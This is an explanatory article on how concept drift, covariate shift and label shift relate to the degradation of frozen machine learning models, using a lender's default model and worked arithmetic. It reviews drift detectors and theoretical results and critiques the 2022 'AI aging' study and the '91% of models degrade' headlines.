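# Model degradation and concept drift in deployed machine learning systems

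## What can change after a model is deployed?

Model degradation is a decline in the quality of a machine learning model's predictions after deployment, while the model itself stays the same. Concept drift is a change in the data over time, specifically in how the model's inputs relate to the correct outputs. Drift often causes degradation, but either can occur without the other. Many research papers and monitoring tools nevertheless treat them as the same thing.

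### A model that predicts loan defaults

A lender wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay. Its records of old loans pair inputs X (income, existing debt, years in the current job, recent missed payments) with an output Y, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted within two years and 0 if not. This recorded outcome is the ground-truth label, the correct answer for that case. A supervised learning algorithm searches for a function h that reproduces the labels from the inputs as well as possible, and the lender then applies h to new applicants. Their ground-truth labels arrive only after a label delay, which for this lender can be two years.

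To score a prediction the lender needs a loss function L, a rule that gives a larger number to a worse prediction. The simplest such rule gives 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one. The model's expected loss (statisticians also call it the risk) is its average loss over the cases that reach it at time t:

R_t(h) = E[L(h(x), y)], for pairs (x, y) drawn from P_t(X,Y)

Here P_t(X,Y) is the joint distribution, the probability at time t of each combination of application and outcome. Suppose the model is wrong about 4% of salaried applicants and 12% of self-employed ones. If four in five applicants are salaried, its expected loss is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 12% = 5.6%. This loss depends on both the model h and the people currently applying for loans. Because the lender has frozen h, the loss can change only if P_t(X,Y) changes.

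Many models give a probability of default instead of a yes or no. Such a model is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that, for example, about 8% of the applicants with a predicted risk of 8% default.

### Covariate shift, concept drift and label shift

The joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) describes who applies. P(Y|X) is the probability of default for an applicant with given inputs.

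In a covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. For example, the lender might start advertising at universities, so that its applicants become younger and have shorter job histories. An applicant with any given record is still as likely to default as before.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the distribution of outcomes given the inputs. For example, mortgage rates rise, and people with the same income, debts and payment history default more often than before. The application forms can look the same as last year's, in which case the change can't be detected from the inputs alone.

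Whether an event counts as concept drift depends on which inputs the lender included in X. If the lender had included the mortgage rate, the rise in rates would have been a change in P(X), and the probability of default given income, debts *and* rate might not have changed. So concept drift often results from a change in a variable that nobody recorded.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) defines label shift as a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays fixed. This definition splits the joint distribution the other way round, as P(Y) P(X|Y). For example, a recession might double the share of defaulters from 5% to 10%, while defaulters as a group keep the same profile as before, and so do reliable borrowers.

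Label shift overlaps with concept drift. Suppose 40% of defaulters and 10% of reliable borrowers have a recent missed payment on file. If 5% of all borrowers default, Bayes' rule gives an applicant with a missed payment a default probability of (0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 17%. If a recession raises the default rate to 10%, that probability rises to about 31%. P(Y|X) has changed, so this label shift is also concept drift. It is an unusually orderly case, because the odds of default rise by the same factor (about 2.1) for every applicant and the ranking of applicants from safe to risky stays the same. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* classifies changes in P(Y) as "virtual drift", on the ground that the decision boundary remains valid. That is hard to accept when defaulters and reliable borrowers can have the same features.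 A lender that rejects anyone with a default probability above 20% should approve this applicant before the recession but reject the same applicant during it.

Pure cases of one type of drift are probably uncommon. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, a survey of the field by Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), points out that P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) are linked by Bayes' rule, so a change in any one of them forces a change in at least one other. It also notes that P(X) and P(Y|X) often change at the same time in practice. Changes can happen suddenly or in small steps. The old and new patterns can also coexist for a while, or an old pattern can return, as seasonal spending does.

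### Degradation belongs to a model, drift to the data

A model has degraded when its expected loss has risen since deployment by more than a stated tolerance ε:

R_t(h) − R_0(h) > ε

Without the tolerance, nearly every model would count as degraded, because expected loss always changes at least slightly.

The definition of concept drift doesn't depend on the model h or the loss L. If mortgage rates change how likely people are to default, P(Y|X) has changed, whether or not anyone has built a model. Two lenders with identical applicants therefore face the same drift, but their models may not degrade equally. If one model relies heavily on an input whose relationship to default has changed, it may degrade badly, while a model that ignores that input may hardly degrade at all.

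*Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (Panda, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) draws much the same distinction. It defines "model drift" through the risk of a fixed model, and describes this as taking "the model perspective instead of the data perspective". Some changes in the data are benign for the model in use, since new cases may fall far from its decision boundary, on the correct side. A shift is harmful if it degrades the model. The paper's formal definition is looser than the inequality above. It requires only that the risk differ before and after the change, so a model that got better because easier cases came in would also count as having drifted.

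A model can degrade even when no better model is available, because the outcome itself may have become harder to predict. In that case, the best attainable loss (the lowest expected loss that any model of the chosen kind could reach on current data) has risen. A replacement could remove only the excess loss, which is the gap between the model's expected loss and the best attainable loss. Model age, the time since the model was last trained on then-current data, is a separate measure, and an old model is not necessarily degraded.

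### How the words came to overlap

The term "concept drift" is older than the formulas now used to define it. *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986) gives two examples of changes in the world. A fox must revise its idea of prey as the rabbit's coat turns brown in summer and loses the brown in winter, and signs of rain stop being reliable after a volcanic eruption. The paper's learning program, STAGGER, could not observe such changes directly, so even this early work inferred drift from its effects. After each failed prediction, the program had to determine whether the error was noise or a sign "that the concept is beginning to drift".

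Widmer and Kubat's *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking* (1993) distinguished "real" from "virtual" concept drift. Real drift was a change in the world, such as in fashion or the meaning of political words. Virtual drift occurred only in the computer's model of the world, for instance because the inputs left out something relevant or the training examples came in a skewed order. "Virtual drift" has a different meaning today. Their system, FLORA3, kept a window of recent examples and tracked its accuracy over the last 20 predictions. If accuracy was below 70% and still falling, which was one of two signs of possible drift, the system discarded the oldest examples. Their later and better-known paper, *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (1996), traced drift to a "hidden context", a circumstance that affects the outcome but is missing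 from the inputs, like the unrecorded mortgage rate. They acknowledged that a learner can only guess when drift has occurred.

The modern formulas draw heavily on *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2014). It defines concept drift as any change in the joint distribution P(X,Y), real drift as a change in P(Y|X), and virtual drift as a change in P(X). The survey also notes that the terminology was not well established, and it lists earlier meanings of "virtual drift", two of which contradict each other: in one the change moves the decision boundary, and in the other it leaves the target concept unchanged. The survey did not fully settle the terminology. Its abstract opens by saying that concept drift "primarily" refers to a changed relation between input and target, which is narrower than its formal definition.

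Both definitions of concept drift are still in use. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) count any change in P(X,Y) as concept drift. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) limits the term to changes in P(Y|X), which its experiments produce by reshuffling the class labels while leaving the inputs unchanged. *CaDrift* (2026) uses "distributional shift" as another name for real concept drift, although most readers would take that phrase to include changes in P(X). *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) uses both definitions in a single paragraph.

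The choice of definition matters because a frozen model's expected loss can change only if P(X,Y) changes. If any such change is called concept drift, as in the broad definition, then every degraded model has necessarily undergone it. Whether P(Y|X) has changed, as the narrow definition requires, is an open question for each degraded model.

A second confusion is between cause and effect. Žliobaitė, Pechenizkiy and Gama write in *An overview of concept drift applications* that patterns in data evolve, that models therefore become obsolete, and that "this phenomenon" is concept drift. "This phenomenon" could mean either the change in the patterns or the obsolescence of the models. "Model drift" is similarly ambiguous, and it is an odd term because a frozen model does not change. Panda and colleagues reserve it for the effect, the change in risk. Yet they first list certain detectors as existing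 tools for model drift, and a page later list the same ones as detectors of real concept drift, which is the cause.

### Two families of detector

The survey by Bayram and colleagues is the most useful guide to the field's inconsistent terminology, though it is inconsistent in one place itself. They grouped terms by mathematical definition. A change in P(Y|X) alone is called "real concept drift", "concept shift", "conditional shift" and "permanent drift", among other names, but "concept shift" can also mean any sudden change. They recommend referring to a type of drift by its formula.

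They then sorted the methods for detecting drift into two main families, along with some hybrid methods and some that draw on other information about the system.

Distribution-based detectors compare the data in a recent window with the data in an older one. A standard statistical test can do this for each input separately. One can also train a second classifier to tell old data from new; if it succeeds, the two sets differ. Detectors that use only the inputs have the major advantage of needing no ground-truth labels, but they also raise alarms for changes in the data that don't affect the predictions.

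Performance-based detectors track the model's errors. The best known is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which keeps a running error rate p and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/i) after i cases, and stores their values as p_min and s_min when p + s is at its lowest. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2·s_min and signals drift at p_min + 3·s_min. For a loan model with 5% errors over 10,000 scored loans, s is about 0.2 percentage points, so a rise in the running error rate to roughly 5.4% signals drift. ADWIN, another standard method, splits a window of recent results into an older and a newer part and raises an alarm when their averages differ by more than a statistical bound. Both methods need ground-truth labels soon after the model makes its predictions.

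Bayram and colleagues focused on this second family. Their search returned 987 publications from 2011 to 2021, of which 66 met their criteria. Among other requirements, a method had to detect concept drift explicitly, using worsening performance of the learner as the sign of drift and not the underlying data distribution.

The survey's justification comes from learning theory. If the examples come from an unchanging distribution, a learner's error rate should fall as it receives more of them, so a marked rise means that the distribution has changed. This is reasonable, but it shows only that something in P(X,Y) has changed, not that P(Y|X) has. The survey nonetheless concludes that drift and degradation are "intertwined phenomena" and that "the existence of one phenomenon articulates the other". This is hard to reconcile with its earlier statements that changes in the data do not always affect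 a model's performance, and that training data which never covered the whole problem is a separate cause of lost accuracy.

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested both families on artificial data streams of 20,000 cases. At the midpoint, P(Y|X) changed in some streams, only P(X) changed in others, and nothing changed in the rest. An old-versus-new classifier detected the change in P(X) within 1,000 cases but missed every change in P(Y|X). The error-based detectors raised alarms on streams where only P(X) had changed, even after Oda had tuned them, as far as their settings allowed, to avoid alarms on unchanging data. At its default settings, DDM raised an alarm in 80% of the runs with no change. Oda acknowledges that none of these detectors reports a *type* of drift, so he scored the response that each alarm implies, such as retraining. People do act on what an alarm seems to imply, but an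 error-based alarm is primarily evidence of degradation, and it takes a further inference to conclude that concept drift has occurred.

From here on, "concept drift" means only a change in P(Y|X). "Input drift" means any measured change in P(X), whether or not P(Y|X) has also changed. A detector without labels can directly establish only input drift. "Covariate shift" means that P(X) has changed but P(Y|X) has not.

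| What changes | Name used from here on | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y∣X) | concept drift | real drift, concept shift, conditional shift, posterior shift |
| P(X), with P(Y∣X) unchanged | covariate shift | virtual drift, sampling shift, feature change |
| P(X), with P(Y∣X) unknown | input drift | virtual drift, covariate shift |
| P(Y), with P(X∣Y) unchanged | label shift | prior-probability shift |
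| A fixed model's expected loss, upward beyond a tolerance | model degradation | model drift |

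## Can a model get worse without concept drift, or survive it unharmed?

A model can get worse without concept drift and can also go through drift unharmed, as some simple arithmetic shows. The examples return to the lender, whose model now predicts only "yes, will repay" or "no" for each applicant. Each wrong prediction counts as one error, so the expected loss is the error rate.

### A different mix of applicants

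Suppose the applicants fall into two groups, A and B, which the lender can tell apart from the application form. The model is wrong about 5% of group A and 25% of group B. Group A makes up 80% of applicants, so the total error is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%

Then a competitor stops lending to group B, and the two groups become equally common. If the people within each group are otherwise like those who applied before, the total error becomes

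0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 25% = 15%

The model has degraded by six percentage points without any concept drift. An applicant with a given set of answers on the form is as likely to repay as before, but the lender now gets more of the kind of applicant its model always predicted poorly. As with the unrecorded mortgage rate, the same change could count as concept drift if nothing on the form distinguished the two groups.

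A covariate shift can also reduce a model's error. If group A made up 95% of applicants, the error would fall to 6%. Other shifts barely change the error. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested monitoring methods on 14 datasets and scored them separately on harmful and benign shifts.

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) shows that a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated when P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not, even though its error rate can change. Its discrimination, meaning how well its scores separate the people who default from those who repay, can also change. Suppose a model correctly gives group A a default risk of 5% and group B a risk of 25%. Those figures stay correct whatever the mix of applicants, but if only group B applied, everyone would get the same score and the model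 could not rank them. Discrimination can also improve when the outcome probabilities become less concentrated around 50%.

Perfect calibration here means that the predicted probability is right for every combination of inputs, not just on average. A model that gave every applicant a 9% risk would look well calibrated with the 80/20 mix, where 9% of applicants would default, but not with the 50/50 mix, where 15% would.

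Label shift has the opposite effect. Van Amsterdam expects it in diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms that serve as inputs. If a clinic starts to receive a higher proportion of sick patients, its model's probabilities will be too low, but the model will still flag the same share of the sick and clear the same share of the healthy. Label shift usually changes P(Y|X), so this is concept drift that damages calibration but not discrimination. Across 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular prediction models, discrimination varied more for models that predict future outcomes than for diagnostic ones, which gives the theory some support. But only 16 of those validations involved diagnostic models, so the comparison is weak.

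### Concept drift that lowers the error, or hides

Suppose a model predicts that every applicant with a short credit history will repay. At first 70% do, so the model is wrong about 30% of them. Then local employers start hiring, and the share who repay rises to 90%. P(Y|X) has changed, so this is concept drift, but the error rate has fallen from 30% to 10%. A detector such as DDM, which looks for a rise in the error rate, would not flag the change.

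A change in the mix of applicants can also offset the effect of concept drift on total error. In the earlier example, groups A and B had a total error of 9%. Suppose concept drift raises the error in group A from 5% to 9%, and over the same months group B stops applying. Group A now supplies all the applicants, so the total error is still 9%, even though the error has almost doubled for the group that used to supply four in five applicants.

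*Concept Drift Detection Through Resampling* uses "concept drifts" to mean changes in the prediction loss. By that definition, there is no concept drift here, but the move from an 80/20 to a 50/50 mix would count as concept drift. Both answers are wrong if concept drift means a change in P(Y|X).

Plotting the error separately for each group would expose the problem, provided the lender knows which groups to plot. Panda and colleagues offer a more general method, TRIPODD, which measures how much each input reduces the model's loss when added to various subsets of the other inputs. It then compares these contributions between an old and a new window of labelled data. The contributions can change even if the total loss does not, so TRIPODD could in principle detect a hidden drift. The same paper's definition of model drift would exclude such a case because it requires the total risk to change.

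### Errors that retraining cannot remove

Suppose the model predicts "yes" for a set of applicants of whom 90% repay, and a recession cuts this to 60%. The error rises from 10% to 40%, and concept drift causes all of this degradation. But "yes" is still the best prediction for these applicants, because "no" would be wrong 60% of the time. If the lender retrains on new data with the same inputs, it should get the same predictions and the same 40% error.

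It helps to split the expected loss into two parts. Write R*_t for the best attainable loss at time t. Then

R_t(h) = R*_t + [R_t(h) − R*_t]

where the part in brackets is the excess loss. In the recession, the best attainable loss rises from 10% to 40% and the excess loss stays at zero. If the share who repay had fallen to 20% instead, the model's error would be 80%, the best attainable error 20%, and the excess loss 60 percentage points. In that case the lender would have a very good reason to retrain.

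The best attainable loss also depends on which inputs the model has. If the lender started recording who still had a job, a new model might get well below 40%.

| What happens | Concept drift? | Error before and after | Excess loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of groups A and B goes from 80/20 to 50/50 | No | 9% → 15% | Depends on whether 25% is the best attainable error for group B |
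| The model predicts "yes", and the share who repay rises from 70% to 90% | Yes | 30% → 10% | None |
| Group A's error rises from 5% to 9%, and group B disappears | Yes | 9% → 9% | 4 points, if 5% is still attainable for group A |
| The model predicts "yes", and the share who repay falls from 90% to 60% | Yes | 10% → 40% | None |

The size of each part also depends on the loss function. Suppose the model outputs a probability of repayment, and the lender scores it by squared loss, (h(x) − y)². In the recession, a model that still predicts 0.9 when the true probability is 0.6 has an expected loss of

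0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33

A model that predicted 0.6 would have a loss of 0.24, so there is now an excess loss of 0.09, the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.6, which retraining could remove. In the hiring boom, the true probability rises from 0.7 to 0.9. If the model keeps predicting 0.7, its loss falls from 0.21 to 0.13, but the best attainable loss is now 0.09, so a new model could do better. A lender that only approves or rejects people may not care about this gap, but one that sets interest rates by predicted risk probably should.

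### When does the best model change?

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) address this question generally in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*. They compare two time windows, W₁ and W₂, and a class of models H, such as all linear models or all decision trees. They define several kinds of "model drift", all of which concern the best model for the data rather than a change in any deployed model.

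Strong model drift means that no single model in H does well in both windows. More exactly, there is some margin C > 0 such that every model in H has an excess loss above C in W₁ or W₂. If the model the lender deployed in W₁ was close to the best one then, it needs replacing in W₂.

Weak model drift requires only that *some* model that was about as good as possible in W₁ has an excess loss above C in W₂. Other models that were equally good in W₁ may still be fine. In an example from the paper's proofs (with a misprint in one rule corrected), an input x is at first always 1 or 2, and the right answer is "no" for 1 and "yes" for 2. The rules "yes if x is at least 2" and "yes only if x equals 2" both make no errors. Later, a third of cases have x = 3, with the right answer "yes". The first rule is still perfect, but the second is now wrong a third of the time. The right answers for x = 1 and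 x = 2 have not changed, so this is a pure covariate shift, and whether it does any harm depends on which rule was deployed.

A further definition, drift in the training result, involves the training algorithm A. Let S₁ and S₂ be training samples from the two windows, and let R₂ be the expected loss in W₂. The training result has drifted if, given enough data, it is highly likely that

R₂(A(S₁)) > R₂(A(S₂)) + C

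In other words, a model trained on new data predicts new cases better than one trained on old data. This comparison is closest to what a lender wants to know.

Hinder and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that if the training algorithm is consistent, meaning that with enough data it gets arbitrarily close to the best model in H, strong model drift implies drift in the training result, which in turn implies weak model drift. If the loss also picks out a single best model, all three are equivalent. Without consistency, none of the implications hold. For example, if an algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same model, retraining with it can't help, even when another model would be much better.

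All of this takes the two windows as given, which is a limitation when changes are gradual. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) describes a quantity whose average rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. Comparing the first half with the second half gives a difference of about 5. Windows close to the two ends would give a difference closer to 10, but each would contain fewer cases. The apparent change in the concept therefore depends partly on where the analyst cuts the data.

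### When concept drift and model drift coincide

Hinder and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that concept drift and strong model drift are equivalent under certain conditions. Outcomes must be yes-or-no, inputs must be numerical, the models must output probabilities, and the loss must be squared loss. H must also be universal, meaning it can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Under these conditions, P(Y|X) changes over a period if and only if the period contains two windows with strong model drift.

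The proof rests on a standard property of squared loss. Write p(x) for the true probability of "yes" given inputs x. Then

E[(h(X) − Y)²] = E[(h(X) − p(X))²] + E[p(X)(1 − p(X))]

The last term is the randomness left in the outcome once the inputs are known, so it does not depend on the model. For a universal class, it is the best attainable loss. The other term is the excess loss, the average squared gap between the predicted and the true probability. A model that matches p remains the best in every window as long as p stays the same, however P(X) changes. If p changes, no single model can match both the old and the new version.

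Each of the theorem's conditions matters. With the right-or-wrong loss used earlier, the recession changed P(Y|X) but "yes" remained the best prediction, so there was concept drift without model drift. Under squared loss, the same change produced an excess loss of 0.09. The theorem also sets no minimum for the margin C. If a probability moves from 0.70 to 0.71, a previously perfect model has an excess squared loss of 0.0001, which counts as model drift in theory but would justify spending almost nothing on retraining.

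Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues point out in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* that comparing P(Y|X) at two times is meaningful only for inputs that occur at both. If nobody over 70 applied last year, there is no earlier probability to compare with this year's for applicants over 70.

### Covariate shift and simple models

Covariate shift is more dangerous for models outside a universal class, and most deployed models are not in one, or at least not obviously. Hinder and colleagues say in their Corollary 1 that covariate shift can't cause strong model drift for decision trees, nearest-neighbour models (which copy the labels of the most similar past cases) and radial basis function networks (which add up many local bumps). But it can for linear regression with squared loss and for support vector machines, which separate two classes by a boundary with the widest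 possible margin. The proof for support vector machines uses a straight boundary, so that part of the result is best read as a claim about linear ones.

Their example shows that a frozen model can become useless, and need retraining, without any concept drift. The model gets two inputs between −1 and 1, and the right answer is "yes" when both have the same sign. In W₁, x₁ is always negative, so the answer is "yes" exactly when x₂ is negative. In W₂, x₁ is always positive, so the answer is "yes" exactly when x₂ is positive. P(Y|X) is the same in both windows, but a linear model that is perfect in one can't be perfect in the other. The rule "yes if x₂ is negative" goes from 0% errors in W₁ to 100% in W₂, and all of that is excess loss, because a new linear model could be perfect in W₂.

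The corollary guarantees that some decision tree works in both windows, but not that training on W₁ will produce it. A tree trained only on cases with a negative x₁ would probably learn the same rule about x₂ and fail just as badly in W₂. The corollary does establish that the old data remain valid, so the lender can retrain a tree on the old and new cases together, whereas with a linear model it may have to discard the old ones.

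Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees*, similarly argue that old data cause trouble only in regions of the input space where their labels conflict with recent ones. Elsewhere, the inputs may be entirely new, so a model only has to learn from them, or nothing may have changed. To find the conflicting regions, their decision tree treats the arrival time of each case as a possible splitting variable during training. Where time is more informative about the label than any input is, by a chosen margin, the tree discards the older cases that don't match the recent ones.

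### Experiments with controlled drift

Hinder and colleagues tested their ideas on eight standard synthetic datasets and three real ones, which covered electricity prices, forest cover and Nebraska weather. Real data may already contain unknown drift, so the team first removed it with a permutation scheme. They then created concept drift by switching labels, and covariate shift by dividing up the input space with a random decision tree. Each dataset then had two versions of P(X) and two of P(Y|X), which gave four combinations. The team trained and tested eight kinds of model on these combinations and repeated everything 1,000 times. The models included decision trees, random forests, nearest-neighbour models, naive Bayes and linear support vector machines.

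Concept drift lowered accuracy for every model on every dataset. Covariate shift did too, except that results for the perceptron (a simple linear classifier) and the linear support vector machine were inconclusive on one synthetic dataset. Accuracy was lower when both changes happened together than under covariate shift alone. The covariate shift result is more important because many people regard covariate shift as fairly harmless. It also supports the warning about decision trees, which lost accuracy even though they belong to a class of models that covariate shift supposedly doesn't affect.

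The team also trained models on two windows combined. After concept drift, these models did worse than models trained on data with no drift, presumably because the old labels contradicted the new ones. After covariate shift, the difference from the no-drift baseline was mostly inconclusive. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour models gained the most from the added data, random forests and two other ensemble methods gained moderately, and naive Bayes, the perceptron and the linear support vector machine did not gain. This roughly matches Corollary 1, which predicts that flexible models, but not simple ones, can absorb new kinds of input.

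These experiments provide little evidence of how often drift is harmful in practice. Switching labels is a severe form of concept drift and is almost certain to hurt a model that learned the original labels. The experiments did not include a hiring boom, where drift makes the existing predictions more accurate, or a recession that adds randomness but leaves the best prediction unchanged. The findings show that covariate shift can harm a model under controlled conditions, but they are much weaker evidence that concept drift always does.

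### What a change in the observed loss implies

Even when labels arrive, the lender measures only the total loss, not its two parts. Suppose its model was about as good as possible in W₁, so that the excess loss was close to zero. Then any later change in its loss is

R₂(h) − R₁(h) ≈ (R*₂ − R*₁) + excess loss in W₂

Hinder and colleagues prove in Lemma 2 that if the best attainable loss has not risen, any rise in the model's loss is excess loss, so a better model exists. They also show that a model that is no longer the best must have a higher loss than before, provided the best attainable loss has not fallen. Theorem 3 combines these results to show that if the best attainable loss is constant and the training algorithm is consistent, retraining helps exactly when the old model's loss has risen. This justifies detectors that monitor errors, with or without concept drift.

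But it depends on the best attainable loss staying constant, and the paper gives an example of each way it can mislead. In one, a threshold rule is perfect at first, and then a random third of the labels become wrong. The error rises from 0% to 33%, but the rule is still the best available. A detector would raise an alarm, but retraining would not reduce the error, as in the recession.

The opposite example is more worrying. Four cases are equally common: x = −1 with the answer "no", x = 0 with "no", x = 0 with "yes", and x = 1 with "yes". Any threshold rule gets at least one of them wrong, since x = 0 has both answers. Suppose the lender uses "yes if x is above −½", which has an error of 25%. Then the "yes" cases at x = 0 move to x = ½. The lender's rule still gets the "no" cases at x = 0 wrong, so its error is still 25%, but a threshold of ¼ would now make no errors. The observed loss has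 not changed, but the best attainable loss has dropped from 25% to zero, so the excess loss has risen from zero to 25 points.

The condition is most plausible when the inputs almost fully determine the right answer and the model class is flexible, as in recognising clearly printed digits, because the best attainable loss is then near zero and likely to stay there. It is much less plausible for loans, since a recession or a boom changes how predictable repayment is.

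An increase in loss is therefore only conditional evidence that a better model exists, and even weaker evidence that P(Y|X) has changed. Gower-Winter and colleagues warn that researchers often infer that a drift detector has found drift because a classifier performs better with it attached. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because the classifier may have improved for other reasons, such as more frequent training on recent data.

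Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, consider the loss a reasonable signal for deciding when to update a model, but unsuitable in general for monitoring changes in the world, because its connection to real drift is "rather vague" and depends heavily on the class of models. Many leak detectors for water networks, for example, treat growing prediction errors as a sign of a leak. *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages* (2024) warns that a model that is too simple may smooth over a change, so that a leak never shows up in the loss, and that an irrelevant change, such as a new ratio of classes, can alter the loss without any real drift. The class-ratio example holds only if the classes do not overlap, since label shift otherwise changes P(Y|X) too.

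*On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* goes further and calls the assumed correlation between model loss and concept drift "invalid". This is right as a general rule, but Theorem 3 shows that loss can still be a sound guide to retraining when the best attainable loss is constant. The paper also argues that no detector of changes in P(Y|X) can be universal, in the sense of raising correct alarms with high probability for every possible data stream, given enough data. Universal detectors exist for changes in P(X) or in P(X,Y) as a whole. Even with every label, a lender would therefore have no guarantee of being able to recognise concept drift.

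## Did the 2022 study of "AI aging" show that degradation is a separate phenomenon?

The study probably did not show this, although part of its argument holds up. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) found in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* that most of the models they tested got worse over time, even on data they had chosen for its lack of abrupt changes. They called this "AI aging" and described it as "a completely different phenomenon" that drift can trigger but not entirely explain. In every example so far, a frozen model got worse because P(X,Y) changed, so a separate cause would be an important discovery.

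### 20,000 simulated deployments

The team used 32 datasets from four industries. Fifteen were about departure delays at US airports, 11 about the next-day closing prices of S&P 500 stocks, four about waiting times at a hospital's outpatient facilities, and two about the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel. Each covered several years, and none had an abrupt change in the target (the number to be predicted).

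The team paired each dataset with four types of model, which gave 128 pairs. These were ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients), random forests (which average many decision trees), XGBoost (which adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors) and neural networks. The model in each pair had to predict well at first, with an R² of 0.7 to 0.9, meaning it explained 70–90% of the variance in the target.

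To simulate a deployment, the team picked a random date t₀, trained a model on the year of data before it, and tested the model on data from dT days later. They called dT the model's age. They measured quality by the relative error

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the mean squared error. A model with an MSE of 4 at training and 6 a year later has a relative error of 1.5. The team ran 20,000 of these simulations with random start dates and ages, apparently for each pair. They then plotted relative error against age, with curves for the median and for the 25th and 75th percentiles.

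### Gradual, abrupt, erratic and seasonal decline

Some models got worse gradually, with error rising no faster than linearly. Others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly, which the paper calls "explosive" aging. In a third pattern, the median error stayed fairly low while the gap between the best and worst runs widened. A user who looked only at the median error could miss this decline.

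In the fourth, seasonal pattern, the error of some airport and hospital models rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, although the original data showed no obvious seasons and the models predicted delays less than an hour ahead. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had a more strongly periodic error, with higher peaks, than one trained on a full year.

*CESNET-TimeSeries26* (2026) reports a related result for computer network traffic. Adding an annual term to a forecasting model made its forecasts worse when the training data covered less than a year, because the model could not distinguish seasonal changes from a longer trend. The term helped once the data covered a full year.

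In the aging study, Vela and colleagues trained a neural network and a ridge regression model on the same weather data. The neural network was accurate for about a year and then degraded explosively, while ridge regression stayed accurate for several years. Both models had the same training and test periods, so a difference in the data can't explain why only the neural network failed.

### What does the 91% count?

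The team observed degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs, or about 117. They do not state how much the error had to rise, or for how long, before a pair counted as degraded. They treat a model as accurate while its relative error is below 2, but they apply that threshold only to two sample datasets. Their figure showing "gradual degradation patterns" includes two examples whose errors they describe as virtually unchanged for several years, so it is hard to tell whether the 91% includes pairs like those.

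Many of the 128 pairs are also similar to each other. Airports and stocks account for 26 of the 32 datasets, and so for 104 of the pairs. Bad weather or a busy holiday can delay flights at many airports at once, and stock prices tend to move together, so the result is closer to a finding about four settings than to 128 independent confirmations.

A model's error on stock prices can also grow just because the prices rise. If a share price doubles, a model with the same percentage error has twice the error in dollars and four times the squared error. Unless the team rescaled the prices, a long rise in the market could raise the relative error to 4 with no loss of accuracy in percentage terms.

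Later headlines omitted these limits. NannyML's *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* (2023), a blog post from a monitoring company, applies the result to machine learning models in general in its title, though its text describes the experiment fairly carefully. Fiddler AI's *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time*, from another monitoring company, attributes that general claim to the study itself. But Vela and colleagues did not sample deployed models, so their figure can't show how many deployed models degrade. NannyML also suggests that input drift or concept drift may explain the rising errors, an explanation Vela and colleagues considered insufficient.

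### The argument that drift is not enough

Vela and colleagues give three main reasons for treating aging as separate from drift. First, some models stayed accurate even though their data drifted, so drift doesn't always cause degradation. Second, different models, or the same type of model with different settings, aged differently on the same data. Third, the team trained models at many random dates, which they believed would minimize the effect of "global data drifts", yet many models still degraded. They conclude that the true causes of aging "should be corrected in the models themselves, and not in the data".

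The first reason is correct, but it shows only that drift is not sufficient for degradation. To show that drift is not necessary, the team would need to find a model that degraded while the data stayed the same. The second reason also doesn't rule out drift as a cause. If two bridges carry the same heavier traffic and only one cracks, the bridges must differ, but the traffic may still have caused the crack.

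Random start dates don't remove drift either. Suppose the target rises by 0.1 a month, the random noise in it has a variance of 1, and a model always predicts the level at its training date. After d months its expected squared error is

1 + (0.1 × d)²

This is 2 after 10 months and 5 after 20, whatever the start date. Averaging over many start dates therefore makes a lasting trend look like a pure effect of age. The error also rises faster than a straight line, even though the trend is steady. This may be relevant to the explosive examples, since the paper describes their data as having "very moderate and predictable growth".

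The design also confounds age with calendar time. The team drew start dates from the same range for every age, so older models were tested on later data. In a ten-year dataset, for example, new models might be tested in years 2 to 5, but five-year-old models only in years 7 to 10. If the later years were harder for any model to predict, raising the best attainable loss, old models would look worse even if a new one could do no better on the same data.

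### Did the relation between inputs and outputs change?

Vela and colleagues excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the target, but they report no measurement of P(Y|X), the relation between the inputs and the target. That relation can change even when the target looks steady. For example, the average delay at an airport might stay the same while bad weather causes less of it and staff shortages cause more.

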